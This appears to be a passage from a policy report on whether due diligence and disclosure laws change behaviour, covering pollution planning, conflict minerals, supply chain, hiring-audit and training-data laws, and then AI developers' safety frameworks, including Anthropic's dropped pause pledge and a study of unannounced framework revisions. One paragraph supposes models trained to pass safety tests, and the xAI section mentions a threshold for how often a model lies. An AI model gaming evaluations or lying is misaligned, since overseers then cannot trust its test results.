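At 55% the certificate does what Ball hopes. Lawsuits alone would not have led the developer to take the precautions, but it takes them in exchange for protection from lawsuits. At 100% it would have taken the precautions anyway, so the certificate makes nobody safer and leaves victims to bear $20 million of expected harm that the developer would otherwise have paid for. At 40% the developer stays out of the scheme. A voluntary scheme is therefore least attractive to the developers with the least to fear from lawsuits, who most need another reason to take care.

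All this assumes that the certifier insists on real precautions. If it instead accepted paperwork costing $5 million, every developer with more than a 5% chance of being sued would be better off with a certificate than with no precautions. The developer in the bottom row would drop the $50 million of precautions it would otherwise have taken, and victims would bear the whole $100 million of expected harm. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to go easy on them. Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", but the public would depend heavily on them because the lawsuits that might have exposed a lax certifier would be gone.

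California has chosen a milder version in SB 813, which lets a court consider a voluntary audit without requiring it to dismiss the claim. A careless audit then does less damage, because a victim can still persuade the court that the auditor missed something. But developers also have less reason to pay for an audit that may not protect them.

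## What have due diligence laws changed where effects were measured?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short to judge its effect on safety. Older laws that impose similar duties give a better idea of what to expect. Of the five cases below, only the first, a group of American pollution laws, has good evidence of a better outcome. The other four mainly changed documents, and one may have made violence worse.

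### Pollution plans in American factories

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states began requiring factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two older ones. Technology-based regulation specifies which equipment a plant must install, and performance-based regulation limits how much it may emit. Under management-based regulation, the plant must study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them, but it chooses the methods and often the goals.

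The hygiene plan in the food plant example is also management-based. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to write such plans, set a limit for each control point, and record what they do when they exceed it. The department does not approve the plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, is management-based too.

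Coglianese and Lazer think this approach works best when companies differ a lot and the harm they cause is hard for regulators to measure. A single rule would suit few of these companies, and an emissions limit would be hard to enforce.

Massachusetts passed the best known of the pollution laws in 1989. The law requires plants to write a plan that states their policy on toxic chemicals and evaluates, for each production unit, the technologies that could reduce the use of these chemicals. Plants do not have to carry out the plan, but according to *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (2010), they must have a planner trained and certified by the state approve a new one every two years, report their chemical use every year, and pay a fee.

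Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether such laws reduced pollution. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those that had to plan with changes at those that did not. The comparison group matters because releases were falling across the country. Suppose releases fell by 40% where plants had to plan and by 20% elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison would show twice the reduction that the laws had caused.

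Bennear found that plants legally required to plan cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an earlier version of her result, in which the difference in reductions was nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. The extra reduction was roughly 30%, but it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants probably made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them.

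Another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller average fall of about 12%. The fall was 24% in states that adopted their programmes early and 5% in those that adopted them late. Early adopters may have more committed regulators or more pollution that is easy to cut, so a law copied from a successful state may do less elsewhere.

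Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own releases. Plants can make mistakes or lie, and closer monitoring may raise the recorded figures if it makes them report more honestly. The totals are also measured in pounds, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Finally, a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount, so a small cut in use can remove all its releases of that chemical from the data. Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such disappearances could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts.

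Even so, her 2007 study is the strongest evidence in this section that a duty to plan can change both decisions and outcomes. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) independently supports the link from decisions to outcomes. It examined some 370,000 projects that American plants carried out between 1991 and 2012 to create less toxic waste. The average project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials helped a lot, but better inventory control had no detectable effect.

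Other management-based schemes did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998. About 300 firms joined and reported large improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston evaluated the programme and found that many of the improvements came before the launch. Water quality in the Charles River in Boston improved significantly, but Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson gave much of the credit to enforcement.

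Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based rules are worth using but too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection. Their explanation of why the rules sometimes work is convincing. Managers often don't look for ways to cut waste and save money because looking takes staff time. When the law requires them to look, they adopt the changes that pay for themselves. This explanation doesn't extend to precautions that cost more than they save. Many experts at a conference Coglianese and Nash organised doubted that planning duties alone could produce large investments or a change of business strategy.

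### Conflict minerals in the Congo

In 2010 Congress tried to use due diligence to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Militias there were taxing or controlling mines that produced tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies listed in the United States to ask whether any of these minerals in their products came from the Congo or its neighbours. If the minerals may have come from there, the companies must investigate their supply chain and file a public report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The law does not forbid them to buy the minerals. The SEC expected initial compliance to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion.

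Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, studied a representative sample of them in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015). It estimated that 67% of companies could not tell whether their minerals came from the region, and found none that could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups. According to later GAO reports, the share of companies that reached at least a preliminary view of where their minerals came from rose from 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015, but was only 53% in 2017.

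The companies had a hard task because a phone maker may be many steps away from the mine, and smelters mix ore from different sources. Enforcement also weakened. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the due diligence part of their reports.

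Studies of violence found more worrying effects. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, compared parts of the eastern Congo where the new policies affected mining with parts where they did not. They found that militias looted civilians more after the policies began, and that fighting moved towards gold mines, which were harder to control. They argue that a militia living off a mine has a reason to protect the miners it taxes, and that militias lost this income and turned to robbery when foreign buyers stopped buying the ore.

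Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, which used data up to 2015. They estimated that, in areas with an average number of mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% relative to their pre-law averages.

These estimates may overstate the law's effect. Just after Congress passed the law, the Congolese government banned mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and a major rebellion broke out in 2012. Both studies compare areas with more and less exposure to mining, which removes region-wide trends, but the rebellion may well have hit mining areas harder. Records of violence in a war zone are also patchy. Much of the early damage came from buyers who avoided the region altogether, years before any company filed a report.

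Still, there is little evidence that the law achieved its aim. The GAO titled its 2024 review *Peace and Security in Democratic Republic of the Congo Have Not Improved with SEC Disclosure Rule*. Section 1502 clearly changed companies' documents. It also changed their decisions, but for many companies the cheapest way to avoid a bad report was to stop buying from the Congo, whether or not a particular mine financed a militia. A due diligence law can therefore do harm if companies find it easier to leave than to fix the problem.

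### Supply chains in Britain and France

Britain and France both require large companies to deal with abuses in their supply chains, but France requires more and lets outsiders enforce its law.

Under section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015, companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. A company that has done nothing can comply by saying so. If a company publishes no statement, the Home Secretary can ask a court to order one, and the company can be fined only if it defies the court.

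An official *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* (2019) estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group that collects companies' modern slavery statements, found much the same in *Modern Slavery Act: Five Years of Reporting* (2021). It also found that no company had faced an injunction for failing to publish, and saw little sign that reporting had improved companies' practices. Compliance was poor for a duty that costs so little to meet, but these counts and reviews of statements had no comparison group, so they can't show how many companies would have acted without the law.

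France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers far fewer companies, only those with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must map risks to people and the environment, assess subsidiaries and suppliers, and include preventive measures, a complaints channel and a way to track results. Anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a trade union, can give the company three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The original bill included fines of up to €30 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify punishment.

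Courts took years to rule on the content of a plan under the law. In February 2023 a Paris court dismissed a case over TotalEnergies' oil project in Uganda on procedural grounds. In December 2023 the same court ruled against La Poste, the French postal company, after a union complained about undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The judges found La Poste's risk map too general to show which activities were dangerous. They ordered a better map, supplier checks based on it, and a complaints channel drawn up with the unions, but refused to dictate specific protective measures. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

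The La Poste case shows that stronger enforcement can improve documents and force a company to set up procedures, but not that subcontractors treated their workers better. Counting plans doesn't help much either. In 2021 the campaign groups Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire could find no plan from 44 of the 263 companies they thought the law covered, or 17%. That is well below Britain's 40%, but France's law covers only very large companies, which are more likely to comply with any reporting law.

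The EU adopted a similar law in 2024 and began to weaken it before it applied to anyone. In December 2025 its legislators agreed to cover only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. They also dropped the common EU rules on civil liability and postponed the duties to July 2029. Companies had complained about cost and lost competitiveness. These changes suggest that a due diligence law with serious penalties is difficult to keep in place as well as to pass.

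### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to the AI safety laws, because it covers AI systems and requires an outside audit. Since 5 July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

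The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 can keep using the tool, but might then be sued under other laws.

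In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no audit broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used one that fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool falls outside the law if a recruiter treats its score as one factor among several and gives it no more weight than the others. The employer decides this itself and does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt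 from it.

An employer also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, because publishing an audit with a low impact ratio would give rejected candidates evidence against it. Published audits may therefore come mostly from employers with good results, and they are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The quality of the audits is a further problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected published audits while building software to automate such audits, and found problems with the reliability of the data, the demographic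 groups included and the impact ratio itself. They work for an auditing company that sells such software, so they have an interest in more demanding audits, but the problems they list are plausible.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department had also checked the websites of 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

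The 17 cases are only potential violations, so the warning about null compliance still applies. But they show that a regulator that looked harder would have found much more to investigate. Local Law 144 has changed documents at a few employers. There is no good evidence on whether it has changed which tools employers buy or whom they hire.

### Training data in California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53, and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted material or personal information. Supporters hoped this would help people choose between products and protect their privacy and creative work.

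Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, looked at what the leading companies posted in the first weeks. OpenAI said in a short document that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data generated by AI systems). Google posted an equally brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the law's list.

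Shen and colleagues judge that none of these documents is specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book would need to be able to search the training data, and no current law requires companies to allow that. They studied only three companies and wrote too soon after the deadline to test whether the companies later changed how they collect data. So far, the clearest effect of AB 2013 is on the documents companies publish, and even that effect is small.

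The law's history helps explain why. According to Shen and colleagues, an early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After industry objections, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", let developers give the amount of data as a general range, and added exemptions. They named no agency to enforce the law and no one to check whether the summaries are true. The Attorney General can probably sue under California's general law on unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Vague summaries are safer for developers, because one that admits to using copyrighted books could face a much more expensive lawsuit from their authors.

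Even these modest duties led to a legal challenge. In late December 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. A similar compelled-speech objection had weakened the conflict minerals rule. xAI also complained that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, and that the main beneficiaries would be its competitors.

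xAI has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the point about consumers is a fair one, and Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism from the other side. A summary detailed enough to be useful would reveal more trade secrets, while one vague enough to protect them is of little use to consumers. Giving the details to a regulator in confidence would partly solve this, but AB 2013 relies on public disclosure alone.

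The food labels that inspired such laws have the same weakness when nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues note that 48% of the products the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing. Companies can also meet a disclosure rule in ways lawmakers did not intend. After Congress required labels to list sesame as an allergen, some food makers added sesame to their products and declared it, since this was easier than proving that the products contained none.

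### Why paperwork can replace compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor, developed the main theory of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it or explain what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These reassured courts, staff and the public, and managers could adopt them while keeping most of their control over hiring and promotion.

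In Edelman's theory, as the same structures spread among employers, lawyers and personnel managers came to regard them as what the law required, and judges then began to agree. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat having such structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the companies subject to a law end up shaping its meaning.

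Symbolic structures can have real effects. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked 708 private employers over three decades to see which diversity measures were followed by more women and black people in management. Diversity training had little effect. Employers that made particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, saw the broadest gains. The employers chose these measures themselves, so the more committed ones may have chosen the better measures. Still, the result suggests that a procedure has more effect when someone is accountable for its results.

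Edelman's theory fits the British slavery statements well but the other cases less neatly. In New York, most employers posted nothing, so they did not comply even symbolically. In California, a company that posts a vague summary may be doing everything AB 2013 requires, in which case the fault lies with the legislators who settled for a summary. Symbolic compliance better describes companies that turn a demanding duty into an easy one. AI developers have plenty of room to do this because nobody has settled what counts as adequate testing of a frontier model.

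### Enforcement, outside checks and measurement

| Law | Enforcement | Outside check | Is there a number to track? | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution planning laws | State agencies | In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner approves each plan | Yes, pounds of chemicals released each year | Lower releases for about six years |
| Dodd-Frank section 1502 | SEC, weaker from 2017 | Rarely compulsory | Not for money that reaches militias | More reports, but no fall in violence |
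| UK Modern Slavery Act | Home Secretary, with no injunctions by 2021 | None | No | More statements |
| French duty of vigilance | Courts, when unions, campaigners or victims sue | Judges, if somebody sues | No | Better plans at some companies |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A city agency that relied on complaints | Compulsory bias audit | Yes, the impact ratio, but with no minimum | A few published audits |
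| California's AB 2013 | No named agency | None | No | Short summaries |

The pollution laws stand out because plants had to report a number every year. Managers, regulators and neighbours could see whether a plant's plan was working. Bennear could also use the numbers to detect an effect, so measurement may explain part of the contrast with the other laws. The French law may have protected some workers without anyone recording it. Legislators cannot tell whether to keep a law if its effects were not measured, but the lack of measurement is not evidence that the law failed.

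Enforcement clearly affects the documents companies produce. Unions in France could get a court to reject a poor plan, while British companies could ignore their duty without consequence. The pollution laws, however, more likely worked because many of the changes saved money. Tougher enforcement does not explain their success, since plants in Massachusetts did not have to carry out their plans.

New York's Local Law 144 has the strictest audit requirement in the table, but employers decided for themselves whether it applied to them, which can undermine an outside check. The frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem because their revenue and computing thresholds leave a large developer little room to claim that it is exempt, and a regulator can list the companies covered.

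This section compares a few very different laws, so it can't separate the effect of one feature from another. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found a lack of systematic research on which kinds of regulation work for which problems, and found that claims about them are too often anecdotal. Bennear and Coglianese's *Flexible Environmental Regulation* describes the gains from flexible rules as generally marginal and sometimes only potential.

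### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Frontier AI meets Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based regulation. Developers differ in their models and methods, and regulators can't easily measure the risk of a catastrophe. Large developers also have the money and expertise to plan properly, which many small factories lacked. Coglianese and Nash thought big multinational firms were much better able than small ones to build effective management systems.

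The main difference is that an AI regulator has no equivalent of pounds of chemicals to track, because the catastrophes SB 53 covers are meant never to happen, while toxic releases happen every day. A regulator could instead track things that happen more often, such as how many attempts to get weapons advice from a model succeed in a standard test, or how quickly a developer fixes a serious security flaw. These measures would be less reliable than pollution data, because developers could train their models to pass the test, and their scores may not predict what the models do in use.

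Researchers also could not repeat Bennear's method, which used thousands of plants in states without a planning law for comparison. There are few frontier developers, and a law in one large state affects nearly all of them at once. Researchers will have to compare each developer with its own past, and the metal-finishing programme shows how misleading that can be. Leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, so a good framework in 2026 is not necessarily an effect of the law.

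The lesson that probably carries over best to AI is that due diligence laws seem most likely to change decisions when they lead a company to find something worth doing anyway. An AI developer that has to examine its security may well find flaws it wants to fix for its own sake, since thieves could take its most valuable asset. It has much less reason to delay a profitable model by six months because of a risk that would fall mostly on other people. None of the five cases offers good evidence that a duty to plan and report, without strong pressure from elsewhere, has led companies to make a sacrifice of that size.

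## Have safety frameworks changed what leading AI developers do?

Leading AI developers made safety promises before any law required them to, and their record of keeping those promises is the baseline for judging the law. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded fifteen companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

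Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

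The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did best on helping people identify AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%, but half of them got full marks without doing anything because they made no models that produce images or sound. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with its scores for individual companies.

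A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company could still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. But some points were easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it partnered with Thorn, a child safety group, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

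The study also has no data from before the commitments, so it can't show that they changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were already doing some of what they promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

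Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. These are the most expensive promises in the frameworks, so they are the best test of whether a framework can constrain a company.

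Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

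Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

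Worry about competitors was behind all this. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of disadvantages that keeping it might bring in future, rather than any it had already faced.

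The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it couldn't.

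Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will still delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

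Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They argue that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

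The argument for honesty is good, but anyone who makes it concedes that the pledge would probably not have stopped Anthropic when it mattered. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by the time of the change, but it would not have prevented the change even if the pledge had been in a framework covered by the law. The law only requires developers to publish and justify such changes, and Anthropic did both on the same day.

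### Changes that developers do not announce

Anthropic was open about dropping the pledge, but developers make many smaller changes to their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many of these changes developers disclosed in their own accounts of the revisions, such as changelogs or announcements. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Comparing twelve pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise, produced 710 entries.

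Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a promise covers, when it applies, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength did not count. Each material change then went into one of three groups, which version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy illustrates:

- **Announced:** the account tells readers that the promise changed and in which direction. Anthropic explained that it was dropping unilateral promises to pause.
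- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the promise, or the group of promises it belongs to, but not how it changed. Anthropic described its new schedule for risk reports without mentioning that it had dropped an old rule, under which a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power triggered a full assessment.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the promise disappeared without comment.

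Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 67%

Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 31%

Anthropic's account of the revision left out most of the individual changes, even though it ran to more than 14,000 words. The table gives the results for the eight revisions that came with some kind of account. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

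| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
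| Meta 2, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Some of the unannounced changes were important. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause or delay if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. Anthropic had softened its best-known promise more than a year before openly dropping it. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In 2025 it made this commitment discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

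Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In 2025 the company removed the number and the dates, leaving only a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Developers can also change a framework without changing its version number. Meta did this in March 2025, when it replaced its file with one that no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones.

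A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, avoids most of this. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the largest. Zhu found that the redline for the next revision, version 3.1, marked all five material changes, but the written summaries published with it did not announce two of them. Zhu therefore proposes that the law should require developers to list every change.

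### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Zhu also recorded the direction of each change. Developers clearly loosened more of their existing promises than they tightened. Of the 306 existing promises that changed materially across the twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%) to another document. Zhu counted a promise as weakened if one part became stronger and another weaker, and without these mixed cases the share falls to 70%. Both figures leave out 173 new promises. If those are added to the original count, the weakened, removed and relocated promises make up just under half of all material changes.

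On the strict reading, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakened promise as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how the promise had changed. Zhu's statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the gap on the strict reading, because it treats each change as independent, when the same people may write the account of a whole revision. Zhu suggests that whoever writes a changelog may be keener to describe what is new, and does not claim that developers hid anything on purpose.

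The lenient rate depends heavily on how the changes were classified. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more reliable. Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. In a small test sample, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's three-way classification for 76% of the changes. The use of Claude is also awkward because its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, but anyone can check the coding using the published data.

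Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The study also examines only companies' written promises, and a company may keep doing something it no longer promises or ignore a promise it still makes. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 left all of Anthropic's existing safeguards in place.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. The two groups contain different companies, so the increase doesn't show that the law made matters worse. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There was also little reason to expect an improvement, because SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material modification but allows it to do so in general terms, without listing every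 promise it changed.

### Separate documents for the law

Another problem with the comparison is that Anthropic did not write its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that, first published on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy that it will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers.

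There is a reasonable case for keeping Anthropic's voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires. The voluntary policy is about the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53's definition of catastrophe starts much lower. Separation lets Anthropic promise more than the law requires. But SB 53 makes a developer comply with its statutory framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if Anthropic misdescribed its voluntary safeguards. Even so, a cautious lawyer would keep the most demanding promises out of the statutory document.

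The split also makes changes harder to follow. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed a detailed plan for auditing its security, including tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic promises in more general terms to test its security controls regularly and have them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two.

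Anthropic's compliance framework goes beyond SB 53 by including a changelog as well as the justifications the law requires. The changelog lists four versions up to July 2026, but Zhu could find only the latest on the website that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the entries against the earlier texts. The entries also suggest that the compliance framework follows Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026, and revised the compliance framework to match on 24 July. Anthropic still sets the threshold that SB 53 holds it to.

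Other developers have reorganised their documents too. According to Zhu, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 in addition to its Preparedness Framework, which it has used since 2023. xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a "frontier artificial intelligence" framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. These dates make SB 53 the obvious explanation for the documents Anthropic and xAI published that December.

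New legal duties do not always make a framework stricter. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying in its changelog that it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require a review only once a year. The change is small, but Microsoft clearly lowered a voluntary promise to the legal minimum.

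xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a different question. Its earlier framework required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version replaced this number with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a promise, and found no published account of any of them. If the revision was a material modification under SB 53, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the statute does not define "material modification", so this may or may not be a breach. But it is the kind of case that the Attorney General could easily look into.

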